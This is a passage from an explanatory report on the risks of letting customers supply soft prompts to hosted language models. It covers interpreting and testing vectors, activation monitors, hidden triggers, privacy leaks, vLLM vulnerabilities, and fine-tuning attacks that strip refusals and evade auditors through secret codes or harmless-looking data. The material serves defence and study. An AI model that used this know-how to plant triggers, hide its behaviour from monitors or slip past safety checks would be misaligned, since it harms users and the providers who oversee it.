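In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) ran a soft prompt through a model and copied the resulting internal states at one layer. They inserted these states into a second run, at the end of a list of descriptions of other tasks, and let the model continue the list. With soft prompts for four classification tasks on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the continuation often named the task and all its labels. Descriptions were generally better for soft prompts that did their task well.

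The method could also expose a bias that a soft prompt had picked up from its training data. Ramati and colleagues trained ten soft prompts on a dataset in which certain words happen to go with certain answers. When those words appeared in a soft prompt's description, the model's predictions tended to be biased towards the matching answers. Someone who had read only the task's instructions wouldn't have known about this bias.

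But the method is fragile. Its results depend on which layer the states come from and which layer they go into, and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 combinations. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) report that the method recovered none of the labels on a large set of new classification tasks. They instead trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B as a translator, using thousands of soft prompts paired with the labels of their tasks. The translator recovered 80% of the labels for tasks it hadn't seen.

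A second translator, trained on more varied tasks, wrote full instructions. As text prompts, these instructions scored 0.22 on overlap with the correct answers, compared with about 0.70 for the soft prompts. The original task descriptions scored only somewhat higher than the translator's instructions, so much of the loss probably comes from replacing a soft prompt with a short text.

The translator's errors are fluent, which makes them a bigger problem for a reviewer than its average score. Given a soft prompt for grading film reviews on a five-point scale, it described a task of sorting messages into invitations, retweets and information. A reviewer could not tell from that text alone that it was wrong. Kongsomjit and colleagues also acknowledge that their translator learned to describe the task but not how the soft prompt performs it. "Rank these applicants by merit" would therefore be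 a correct description of the task for both a fair soft prompt and the discriminatory one that Khashabi and colleagues imagined.

Even people who have the training data can find it hard to explain how a soft prompt does its task. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) trained soft prompts to grade text as human raters had. It concludes that the prompts probably combine information about the meaning of the task, how the rating scale is used and the habits of the particular raters, and that its experiments couldn't cleanly separate these.

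A simpler approach is to ask the model what a soft prompt means. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* trained four vectors to have the same effect on Gemma 3 4B as the instruction "Be concise." When the vectors stood alone before the user's message, as they normally do, the model described them with answers such as "Rewrite." A soft prompt for answering in Spanish produced descriptions in Spanish. The study then trained the vectors inside short phrases such as "Be ___" and "You should ___", and the model described them as "Be concise." and "Please respond in Spanish."

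The third test used a behaviour that nobody had described in words, a brooding literary style that the researcher produced by altering the model's internal states. Descriptions of the framed soft prompt included "Emulate J.G. Ballard", which was close, and the names of characters who don't exist. All three behaviours were harmless, and the researcher already knew what they were. The descriptions also become clearer only if the soft prompt's maker cooperates by training it inside a phrase. A provider could require this, but it would have no proof that a clear description was accurate.

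In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) proposed checking a learned vector's description by replacing the vector with it and measuring whether the model still behaved the same way. They trained single vectors for seven behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, including flattery, refusal and wrong answers. On average, the vectors moved the model 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to that in the training examples, and the descriptions moved it 83% of the way. In one clear failure, a vector that made the model overuse the word "like" had its full effect, but its description had about a third of that effect.

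A provider could check any uploaded soft prompt by comparing the model's answers when given the soft prompt with its answers when given a written description of it. Agreement would suggest that the description covers ordinary behaviour, but it wouldn't show what the soft prompt does on untested inputs.

The most reliable descriptions of soft prompts came from researchers who also had the training data. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) studied datasets of number sequences written by a model that had been told to love a certain animal. They trained a soft prompt of 128 vectors on each dataset, asked the model to state it as text, and kept the sentences that best predicted the data. On Qwen2.5 7B, 18 of 20 runs named the animal. An earlier method that also asked the model to state its soft prompt, but didn't search for the most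 predictive sentences, named it in 7 of 20. A provider with only a customer's vectors would lack the data needed to score descriptions this way.

Hu and colleagues had much less success when the animal preference came from altering the first model's internal states rather than from a written instruction. In about a third of those runs, the search found a description that named the animal but selected a different one. They suspect that a text prompt can't express everything that altering the internal states does.

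A description of a soft prompt can also look more informative than it is. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), soft prompts helped the image model Qwen3-VL 8B find objects in unfamiliar kinds of pictures. When asked directly about the vectors, the model usually treated them as a blank space, their starting value. The researchers then had it describe the objects in each picture with the soft prompt active, and condensed the descriptions into an instruction. The instruction scored 12.5, and the best soft prompts scored 14.7. But the same procedure without a soft prompt produced an instruction that scored 12.2, so very little of the first instruction's value came from the vectors.

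None of these studies tested vectors trained to produce a false description. Khashabi and colleagues did train vectors to have a false nearest-word translation, and the vectors performed their tasks almost as well. It seems plausible that a vector could do one thing and lead the model to describe another, particularly since the vector also influences the model while it writes the description, as the Spanish answers show. For now, these methods can help an honest customer find mistakes in a soft prompt, but a provider can't rely on them against a customer who is trying to hide something.

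### Testing behaviour before activation

A provider can test a soft prompt without understanding it. Before activating the soft prompt, the provider could send the model the same requests with and without the vectors and compare the answers. This works well for large effects. If a soft prompt made the model comply with one in ten of the harmful requests it normally refuses, a test of 50 such requests would miss the problem only about 0.5% of the time.

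Rare effects are much harder to find. If a soft prompt causes bad answers on a fraction r of inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss the problem is (1 − r)ⁿ. If it affects one input in 10,000, the chance that 10,000 tests all miss it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 tests. At the same rate, a customer who makes a million calls would get about 100 bad answers.

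Running more tests is affordable. With 500 tokens in and 300 out, at the illustrative prices of $1 and $5 per million tokens, 30,000 tests would cost about $60. Recognising a bad answer is harder. If the grader catches only half of the bad answers, 10,000 tests miss the problem 61% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the inputs the soft prompt will be used with. It doesn't cover a soft prompt that causes bad answers only when the input contains a particular phrase, since random tests might never include that phrase.

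Testing in advance suits a service where a customer uploads one soft prompt and uses it for months, since $60 is then trivial. But a customer who searches for a soft prompt through queries may send 8,000 candidates. Running 10,000 tests on each would cost $160,000, while the search itself costs about $520. The provider would have to use lighter checks during the search and save the full test for the version the customer wants to keep.

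### Watching the model in use

A classifier that checks the model's answers can detect forbidden content in an answer, such as instructions for making a weapon, whatever prompt produced it. It can then block that answer before the customer sees it.

A classifier that checks answers one at a time can't find harm that appears only across many answers. Each ranking from the discriminatory soft prompt might look reasonable, and the discrimination would appear only in a comparison of many applicants. A classifier also can't easily tell that an answer is false, and one of the vectors Hewitt and colleagues trained did nothing except produce wrong answers.

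Another difficulty is that even an accurate classifier can give mostly false warnings when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose it catches 99% of bad answers and wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones. In a million answers with 100 bad ones, it would catch 99 and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only 9% of its warnings would be right. The provider could block all the flagged answers with little effect on most customers, but it couldn't reasonably close an account because of one warning.

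Monitoring the model's activations could in principle reveal more. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* used sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into recognisable features. At a middle layer, the autoencoder's error for the ordinary "concise" soft prompt was roughly 50 times that for random text. A provider could easily detect such a large error.

But this soft prompt was harmless. The error was much smaller for the Spanish soft prompt, and training the vectors inside a phrase brought it down towards the normal range. Unusual activations therefore show that an input isn't ordinary text, which the provider already knew, and normal activations don't show that a soft prompt is safe.

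Another option is an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that such models can handle questions quite unlike those in their training. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) repeats a warning from an oracle's developers that it often answers even when its confidence is low, and cites a test on safety tasks that found about half of the free-text answers too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for particular concepts in oracles that had further training. An oracle might give a reviewer a lead to follow up with tests, but its failure to report a problem would be little evidence that a soft prompt is safe.

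### Limits on size, and records

A provider could also cap the number of vectors. This limits storage and the amount of information a customer can send, but it is a poor limit on behaviour. The soft prompts in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* had one to three vectors and matched the best of six sizes of LoRA adapter, which had over 20,000 times as many trained numbers. Hewitt and colleagues needed only one vector to make a model refuse or give wrong answers. A cap would help against a given harm only if the provider had tested its model and found that the harm takes more vectors than the cap allows.

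Limiting the size of the numbers in each vector has a similar weakness. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that training could make their vectors unusually long, but when they added a penalty to keep the length near normal, control over the model generally improved slightly, at least in training with varied phrasing. Requiring vectors to stay close to real words wouldn't be enough either, since Khashabi and colleagues trained theirs to meet that requirement.

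Records let a provider investigate harm, though they don't prevent it. If the provider keeps the old model and stores each soft prompt with the account, date and model version, it can rerun the same vectors after a complaint and see whether they caused the problem. It can also look for other customers who use the same file. Separately trained soft prompts with the same effect would be harder to find, because training from different random starting points gives different vectors even for the same task.

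### Comparing text, training data and vectors

How much a provider loses by accepting vectors instead of text or training data depends on how much it can learn by inspecting those, and neither fully reveals what it will make the model do.

| Reviewer has | What the reviewer can read | What else the reviewer can do | What may escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text prompt | All of it | Change a line and see what happens | Words that affect the model in unexpected ways |
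| A training dataset | Every example, though there may be thousands | Search it, or train a soft prompt on it and get a description | Traits that no example shows |
| A bare vector | Nothing directly | Test it and get an approximate description | Rare behaviour, and whatever the description omits |

Hewitt and colleagues found that plain text can have unexpected effects. Their model gave "lack" as a synonym for a vector that produced one-sentence answers. When they asked the unmodified model for "a lack answer", its average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model. A person reading that prompt would probably think "lack" was a typo.

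Datasets can hide more, since a model fine-tuned on the number sequences that Hu and colleagues studied can develop a preference for a particular animal, although the data contain only numbers. Hu and colleagues gave another language model examples from the data and had it search for a prompt that fitted them, but it never named the animal in 20 runs. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) likewise reports that automated auditors, which could read the training data and query the resulting model, detected this kind of dataset least often of all the attacks tested.

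Even so, a reviewer who has text or data usually has some idea of what the customer wants, and can ask about anything odd. A reviewer who has only a vector has to rely on the customer's account of its purpose and look for behaviour that contradicts it.

A provider could ask customers to submit their training data along with the vector, then train its own soft prompt on that data. The two vectors would probably differ even if the customer's did come from that data, so comparing their numbers couldn't confirm where the customer's came from. The provider could compare how the two soft prompts behave, but it would have little reason to load the customer's when it could use the one it had trained itself on data it had seen. A hospital that wants to keep its patient records private couldn't use a service with this requirement.

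## Soft prompts from third parties and faults in serving software

A customer who downloads a soft prompt from a stranger usually gets the vectors and a description, but not the training data. NovelAI's users shared module files this way. A customer who means no harm may still end up with a model that misbehaves, or send the provider a file that crashes its server.

### Triggers hidden in a soft prompt

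A hidden trigger, also called a backdoor, is a word or phrase that makes a model give an answer an attacker has chosen. The model behaves normally on everything else, so tests that don't include the phrase won't reveal the problem. Suppose a company filters scam emails with a downloaded soft prompt, and the prompt's maker has planted a phrase that lets through any email containing it. The maker can then get scams past the filter by including the phrase. The attacker has to get the phrase into the model's input, so the most exposed applications are those that process text from the public, such as email filters and tools for sorting job applications.

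Cai, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BadPrompt*, call their work the first study of this attack on soft prompts. They imagine a malicious company that plants a trigger while training a prompt on a customer's data. Their experiments used RoBERTa-large, two ways of training soft prompts, and five datasets for tasks such as judging reviews and sorting questions by type. Each category had only 16 training examples.

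An attack like this has to make the trigger work without lowering accuracy on ordinary inputs, because a drop might alert the customer. With four older attack methods, adding more poisoned examples made the trigger work more often but sharply lowered ordinary accuracy. One dataset had only 32 training examples, so a few poisoned ones made a large difference. Cai and colleagues report that their method made the trigger effective, kept ordinary accuracy high and beat the older methods by a large margin.

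In this experiment, Cai and colleagues adjusted the language model's weights along with the prompt, and they assumed a victim who downloads the whole model. A customer who loads a stranger's soft prompt on a hosted service would be using the provider's original weights, so the experiment doesn't show that a soft prompt could carry the trigger by itself.

There is still good reason to think that vectors alone could do it. A written instruction can tell a capable model to treat one phrase differently from everything else, and every written instruction is also a soft prompt. A trained soft prompt could hide the same rule, whereas anyone can read the written instruction. Only an experiment on a current model would show how reliably the trigger would work and whether it would affect ordinary answers enough for a customer to notice.

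A customer worried about triggers could ask the maker for the training data, search it for odd phrases and train a new soft prompt on it.

### What a soft prompt reveals about its training data

Sharing a soft prompt is also a risk for its maker, because the vectors may reveal something about the data used to train them. For example, a hospital that trains a soft prompt on patient records could expose patient information even if it shares only the vectors. A small file does not guarantee privacy, since twenty vectors have room for more than 20,000 words of plain text.

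Researchers often measure this kind of leak with membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a record tries to tell whether it was in the training data. The attack works because models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on. If a hospital trained its soft prompt only on records of patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was included would reveal their diagnosis.

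*Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests this attack on a soft prompt for judging film reviews with RoBERTa-base, a small model. The attack scored 0.561, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one review from the training data and one from outside it, the attacker would identify the training review about 56% of the time. This is a small leak on average, but a few unusual records could be much easier to identify.

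Other kinds of prompt have leaked more about their training data. *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Prompts in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023) studied learned prompts for image models and reached 93% accuracy at membership inference on one dataset. Training for too long or on too little data increased the leakage. The study also found that statistics about the whole dataset were harder to hide than the presence of one record. A hospital might therefore hide whether any one patient's record was used and still reveal what share of its patients had a certain condition.

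*On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning* (2024) found that text prompts containing training examples were much more vulnerable to membership inference than fine-tuned models that performed about as well, although larger models leaked less about their prompts. Those prompts contained the examples themselves, so the result doesn't apply directly to soft prompts. But it suggests that a customer shouldn't assume prompting is more private than fine-tuning just because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

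The main protection that researchers have proposed is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, let M be the training procedure, and let S be any set of possible results. The procedure is private to the degree given by ε and δ if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for failure. *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) offers this kind of protection for text prompts, soft prompts and prefixes. For soft prompts, the training program limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total, so nobody looking at the finished vectors can be very sure whether a given record contributed.

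With ε set to 8, the attack on the film-review prompt scored 0.526, so the protection removed more than half of the attack's advantage over guessing. But the formal guarantee at that setting is weak. It allows some results to be almost 3,000 times as likely with a person's record as without it, because e⁸ is about 2,981. A hospital that wanted a stronger guarantee would have to add more noise.

This protection tends to reduce accuracy, because both the limit and the noise keep the vectors from fitting the task as well as they could. The loss is usually larger with only a few dozen training examples, since each one makes up more of the total that the noise has to obscure. *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Prompts in Visual Prompt Learning* also found a trade-off between protection and usefulness.

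Wang and colleagues combine this protection with a way to make soft prompts for a proprietary model. The provider trains a small, weaker model to imitate its large one and gives the small model to the customer. The customer uses private data to train a soft prompt for the small model. The provider then uses only public text to train a new soft prompt for the large model. This training looks for vectors that make the large model's predictions resemble those of the prompted small model, and that change the large model's predictions in much the same way as the customer's prompt changes the small model's.

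Wang and colleagues report good results on five classification datasets and two writing tasks. The provider never sees the private training data, though it still sees the text of later requests. The method could suit a hospital, but it requires the provider to share a model that imitates its own. A company like Anthropic, which works to stop outsiders from distilling its models, may not want to share such an imitation.

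This transfer might also remove some hidden triggers. The provider trains the new soft prompt to match the old one using only public text, so a trigger that never appears in that text might not carry over. The method was designed for privacy, so this is a guess that a provider would need to test before relying on it.

### Sharing adapters and caches instead

An adapter from a stranger can probably do more harm than a soft prompt, so the soft prompt is the safer one to accept for a task that both handle well. In toy experiments by Petrov and colleagues, an adapter taught a model to count digits when a prefix of the same size could not. A malicious adapter might therefore add abilities that the model lacks, while a soft prompt is more likely to be limited to what the model can already do.

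A precomputed cache of ordinary text is easier to check than either. A recipient with the same text and model can recompute the cache and compare the two, allowing for small rounding differences. This repeats the computation that the cache was meant to save, but the recipient has to do it only once. A trained cache can't be checked this way because no text produces it. It also sets keys and values in every layer, which gives its maker more control than a soft prompt would.

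Ordinary caches carry a different risk when several customers share them. *Security*, a guide for the widely used open-source program vLLM, which runs language models, explains that a server answers faster when the start of a prompt is already in its cache. Someone who guesses the start of another customer's prompt can therefore confirm the guess by timing the answer. The guide cites research in which this worked almost perfectly with eight tokens. Operators can prevent this attack by adding a secret value to each customer's requests so that customers don't share cached text.

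If a server cached soft prompts as it caches text, an outsider could download a published soft prompt, send it to the server, and use the response time to find out whether another customer was using it. Nobody could guess a private soft prompt this way, because it has too many possible values.

### Who should answer for a shared file

If a shared soft prompt causes harm, legal liability will depend on contracts and local law. It is easier to identify who could have prevented the harm, and this seems a reasonable basis for dividing responsibility.

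A maker who plants a trigger in a soft prompt deserves most of the blame, but may be anonymous and impossible to find. An honest maker whose soft prompt picked up a bias from its training data deserves less, particularly if they published the data and explained what they had tested.

The customer chose the file and knows what it is for. A company that uses a stranger's soft prompt to reject job applicants can't reasonably excuse itself by saying it didn't know how the vectors worked. It could have tested the soft prompt on applicants from different groups, or chosen a method it understood better. If the soft prompt's maker has disappeared, an applicant who was treated unfairly may have only the company to complain to.

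A provider that only loads files on its customers' instructions has less responsibility for the model's answers, because it may not know what the soft prompt is for. It takes on more if it runs a catalogue of soft prompts, recommends one, or keeps serving a file after credible complaints. Only the provider can protect the server, so it bears at least part of the blame if one customer's file exposes another customer's data.

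### A series of faults in vLLM

vLLM can accept vectors in place of text, and NVIDIA's Dynamo passes customers' vectors on to it. Since November 2025, researchers and developers have reported several security faults in this feature. Each has a number in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

The first was CVE-2025-62164, published on 20 November 2025. vLLM reads vectors from a file format that can store a grid of numbers compactly by listing only the nonzero entries and their positions. vLLM didn't check that these positions were valid before it filled in the grid. According to *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a malformed file could make the program write outside the memory reserved for the grid, which could crash the server and might let an attacker run code on it. The official advisory, GitHub's *vLLM deserialization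 vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2025), warns that anyone with access to the interface could exploit the fault. It credits the AXION Security Research Team with the discovery.

The developers' fix, in version 0.11.1, turned the feature off unless an operator enabled it. Miggo, a security company that analysed the change, found that it didn't add the missing check. The same change also required operators to enable a similar setting before the server would accept vectors computed from images. Image vectors of the wrong length could crash the server, a fault that GitLab's *CVE-2025-62372* (2025) traces back to the version that first accepted them.

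Turning the feature off protected only operators who didn't use it. On 8 January 2026, a second advisory, GitHub's *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164* (2026), described the fix as "not sufficient" because it hadn't addressed the root cause. Version 0.13.0 added the check. The problem didn't get its own CVE number, CVE-2026-56340, until 20 June, so an operator whose security software tracked only CVE numbers could have gone more than five months without learning that the first fix was incomplete.

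VulnCheck's *vLLM* (2026), the official CVE record, rates this fault 8.8 out of 10, on the assumption that an attacker could read and change data as well as stop the server. But the government analysts' own assessment, in NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026), counts only the loss of service. A crash interrupts customers' work, but an attacker who could run code might also steal their data, so a provider with many customers should plan for the worse case until someone rules it out.

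CVE-2026-55514 followed on 6 July 2026. GitHub's *vLLM denial of service via prompt embeds on M-RoPE models* (2026) explains that some requests containing vectors could crash the whole server if the model used M-RoPE, a way of marking positions that is common in models that handle images. The vectors didn't have to be malformed, so an honest customer could have crashed the server by accident.

The last of the four, CVE-2026-73557, appeared on 13 August. By then vLLM accepted vectors in its chat interface as well as in the simpler interface where the feature began. GitHub's *vLLM* (2026) reports that the check added earlier could fail in the chat interface when the server handled several vector inputs at once, because it relied on a setting shared by the whole program. The record rates this fault lower, at 6.3, and lists a limited loss of service as its only effect.

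| Fault | Made public | Versions affected | Possible effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-62164 | 20 November 2025 | 0.10.2 to before 0.11.1 | Crash, possibly running an attacker's code | Feature off by default in 0.11.1 |
| CVE-2026-56340 | 8 January 2026, numbered 20 June | 0.10.2 to before 0.13.0, with the feature on | Crash, possibly memory corruption | Check added in 0.13.0 |
| CVE-2026-55514 | 6 July 2026 | 0.12.0 to before 0.24.0, on some models | Crash of the whole server | Fixed in 0.24.0 |
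| CVE-2026-73557 | 13 August 2026 | 0.20.2rc0 to before 0.26.0, with the feature on | Limited loss of service | Fixed in 0.26.0 |

Because the version ranges overlap, an operator who turned the feature on for a model with M-RoPE had at least one of these faults in every version from 0.10.2 until 0.26.0. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the three 2026 faults when it reviewed them, but attackers have had little reason to look for such faults because few services accept vectors from strangers.

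### What vLLM now advises

vLLM still leaves prompt embeddings off by default. Its *Prompt Embedding Inputs* warns that vectors of the wrong shape may crash the program and tells operators to enable the feature only for trusted users. When NVIDIA describes the same kind of input as "secure", it is referring to the privacy of the customer's text, not the safety of the server.

One of NVIDIA's designs avoids much of the problem by having customers send text to an intermediary program, which checks the request, converts the text into vectors and forwards them to the server. Because outsiders never supply vectors, this protects the server from malformed files, but it also prevents customers from using soft prompts.

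vLLM now limits the expanded size of a customer's vectors to 2 GiB by default and checks the size before reserving any memory. vLLM added this kind of limit because a file of a few hundred bytes can otherwise expand to hundreds of gigabytes. The limit is very generous for soft prompts. With 4,096 numbers per vector at 16 bits each, 2 GiB holds 262,144 vectors, some 13,000 times as many as a prompt of 20. NVIDIA sets a limit of 10 MB for Dynamo, which leaves room for about 600 vectors at the 32-bit precision it recommends.

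The guide warns just as strongly about adapters. It calls loading them while the server is running "not a secure operation" and advises operators not to enable the feature where untrusted customers can reach the server. It advises operators who need the feature to let only trusted administrators use it. A provider that follows this advice can still offer adapters, but its own staff or software has to decide which ones to load.

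Restricting either feature to trusted users works only if the operator controls who can reach the server. vLLM's built-in access key doesn't cover every route to the model, so the guide recommends putting a program in front of the server to block everything the operator hasn't chosen to expose.

### Which dangers better software can remove

All four vLLM faults were ordinary bugs, and three came from reading a file format more flexible than soft prompts require. In a fixed number format, twenty vectors for a given model always take the same number of bytes. A provider could accept only a plain list of that length and reject values that aren't finite numbers. The file would then contain no positions or dimensions for an attacker to falsify. This would fit the proposal by Yang and colleagues, who ask for vectors of a fixed length.

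A simpler format wouldn't have prevented the crash on models with M-RoPE, because even valid vectors could trigger it. The developers could have caught it by sending vectors to each type of model they support before releasing a new version. Features with few users often get less testing of this kind, and two of the three later faults involved incomplete repairs of the first. A provider that adopts the feature now should expect more bugs.

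But this isn't a strong reason to refuse soft prompts permanently, since other kinds of input carry similar risks. vLLM also limits the size of images and audio after decoding, because a small compressed file can expand until the server runs out of memory. Providers manage that risk and still accept images. They could manage the risk from soft prompts by reading uploads in a separate process with no access to other customers' data, so that a malformed file would crash only that process. If the provider trains the soft prompts itself and keeps the vectors on its servers, it doesn't have to read customers' vector files.

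Checking that a soft prompt file has the right length and contains only ordinary numbers cannot reveal a hidden trigger or stop the prompt from leaking its training data, and neither can any other format check. These risks come from sharing trained values that no one can interpret, so they would remain even if vLLM had no bugs, and they also apply to adapters.

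## What the dispute over fine-tuning interfaces implies for soft prompts

Several large providers already offer fine-tuning interfaces, which let customers change a model in ways nobody can read. OpenAI opened one for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. Researchers soon attacked these interfaces, providers added checks, and OpenAI is now closing its self-serve version.

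Given this history, supporters of soft prompts can argue that a provider that lets customers retrain its model has no good reason to refuse vectors that leave the model unchanged. Yang and colleagues defend the safety of their proposal by comparing vectors with text. The comparison with fine-tuning is a separate defence that could succeed even if theirs failed.

### How a fine-tuning interface works

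The customer uploads a file of example conversations. Each one has a system prompt s (the developer's standing instructions), a user's message u, and the answer a that the model should give. The provider then looks for a change Δθ to the model's weights θ that makes those answers more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as minimising

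Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

A fine-tuning customer can send requests to the altered model by name but never receives its weights. A provider that trained a soft prompt P for the customer could use the same training file and minimise nearly the same sum, Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | P, sᵢ, uᵢ; θ), but training would change P instead of the weights θ. A dataset meant to stop a model from refusing is therefore a concern for both services, although the training might succeed in one and fail in the other.

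A provider can find out who a fine-tuning customer is, screen the training examples, test the finished model before releasing it to the customer, and monitor its answers afterwards. Most of the effort has gone into screening. According to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), providers run classifiers over a dataset and reject it if too much looks harmful. However, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) report in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that while OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock service had moderation systems for fine-tuning, Google's Vertex AI had none.

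### What ten examples did in 2023

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's interface and Llama 2 on their own machines. To measure the effect, they wrote 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 then rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness.

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo follow nearly any harmful instruction, including kinds that the examples didn't cover. Ten other examples with no openly harmful text had much the same effect, so a filter for harmful text wouldn't have been enough. Fine-tuning on ordinary public datasets also weakened both models' refusals, though less. A customer could therefore damage a model's safety training without meaning to. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may lose some of that training as it learns something new, or that training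 it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to refuse.

Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief on the same work, concludes that the ten examples removed the restraints on behaviour the models had already learned and didn't teach them new harmful behaviour. Fine-tuning is better than soft prompts at teaching models new skills, but that advantage seems to have played little part in the attack.

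The experiment used a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and providers have since added screening. It explains why people began to worry about these interfaces, but it can't show how well today's checks work.

### Whether the checks hold

The attacks of 2025 got past the newer checks too. Murphy and colleagues, most of them at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They report that the resulting models complied fully with requests for help with serious crimes, despite the moderation systems two of the three services used. Three of the four OpenAI models they tested for general ability did about as well on a broad exam after fine-tuning as before. Text prompts that defeat refusals often make the answers worse, so this result is a reason to consider fine-tuning the more serious threat. A provider testing soft prompts should measure the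 quality of the harmful answers as well as how often the model refuses.

In similar work listed by the UK AI Security Institute, Davies, Winsor and colleagues used harmless-looking data to get past the detection systems on OpenAI's fine-tuning interface. Their paper, *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, calls for stronger safeguards.

Accidental damage also persists, at least in small open models. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained adapters for two such models on two harmless datasets, then counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. The share rose substantially in every case. It rose much less when they trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, which suggests that the new content caused most of the damage.

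They also repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the model from one run fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests and the model from another fulfilled 82%. A provider that has approved a customer's dataset therefore can't assume that a second run on the same data will be as safe as the first. It has to test each finished model, and would probably have to test each finished soft prompt too.

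### What an automated auditor can catch

A provider with many customers would have to automate most of this testing. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* used Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor, giving it tools to investigate each fine-tuning job before rating its risk from 0 to 10. The study included eight attacks and five harmless jobs, and repeated each audit 20 times. The table shows the share of audits of attacks that scored above the alarm threshold, with the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of either 0% or 1%.

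| What the auditor could use | Caught, no false alarms | Caught, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the original and tuned models | 0% | 1.4% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| The training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| The data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| The same, plus harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% |

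The study's headline result, the 56.2% in the last row, depends on allowing a single false alarm. Auditing five harmless jobs 20 times each gives 100 audits, so a 1% false-alarm rate is one false alarm. With a threshold high enough to avoid it, the same auditor caught only 6.2% of attacks. The 45.3% in the row above is steadier. The auditor also improved when a second agent reviewed ten separate audits before giving a score. Using only the data and questions to the models, this arrangement caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms.

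False alarms would be a practical problem for a large service. At a rate of 1%, 200,000 honest jobs would lead to 2,000 wrong accusations. However, some of the alarms in the study had a basis, because a few of the harmless datasets had weakened the model's refusals.

The training data helped mainly because the auditor could use it to work out what to try. Some attacks teach the model a secret code and leave its behaviour in plain language unchanged, so testing it with ordinary harmful requests does not reveal the attack. An auditor that has seen the data can learn the code and ask its questions in it. A provider that receives a finished soft prompt does not have the training data, so it would have only the tools in the first two rows of the table.

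Those rows may be too pessimistic about soft prompts. Teaching a model a new code means giving it a new skill, and prefixes did this badly in the toy experiments by Petrov and colleagues. If soft prompts can't support attacks that rely on a new code, a standard set of harmful requests would expose a larger share of the attacks that remain. But a capable model may already know many simple codes, and a soft prompt could also make the model respond to a secret phrase the auditor never thinks to try.

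### Defences during and after training

Another approach monitors the model's internal state while it is in use. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations at the last token of a request and estimates the probability that the request is harmful. The probe detected over 99% of harmful requests written in secret codes, including kinds of code it hadn't seen in training, with low to moderate false alarm rates. It wasn't trained on the kind of attack that Davies and colleagues used, and the study leaves testing it against that attack to future work.

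The probes also worked on fine-tuned models that had not supplied their training examples. This is mildly encouraging for soft prompts, which don't alter the weights. But at least one harmless soft prompt produced activations very unlike those of ordinary text, so a provider would have to check that the probes still worked with soft prompts loaded, and perhaps train them on examples that included soft prompts.

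Providers can also try to repair a model after fine-tuning. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave fine-tuned models a little more training on a single example of a refusal. A Llama 3 model trained on 100 harmful examples complied with 95.5% of harmful requests before the repair and none after it. Mistral and Qwen models fell to slightly below their original compliance rates of 23.6% and 12.1%. On GPT-4.1, harmless training on database queries had raised compliance from zero to 12.4%, and the repair brought it back to zero. The researchers used ten examples for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's interface required at least that many. The repair hardly affected performance on the customer's task.

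These are very good results for a method that needs so few resources. The harmful datasets in the comparison included hidden triggers but not secret codes, so it is unclear whether the repair would remove the kind of behaviour that the auditor found hard to detect.

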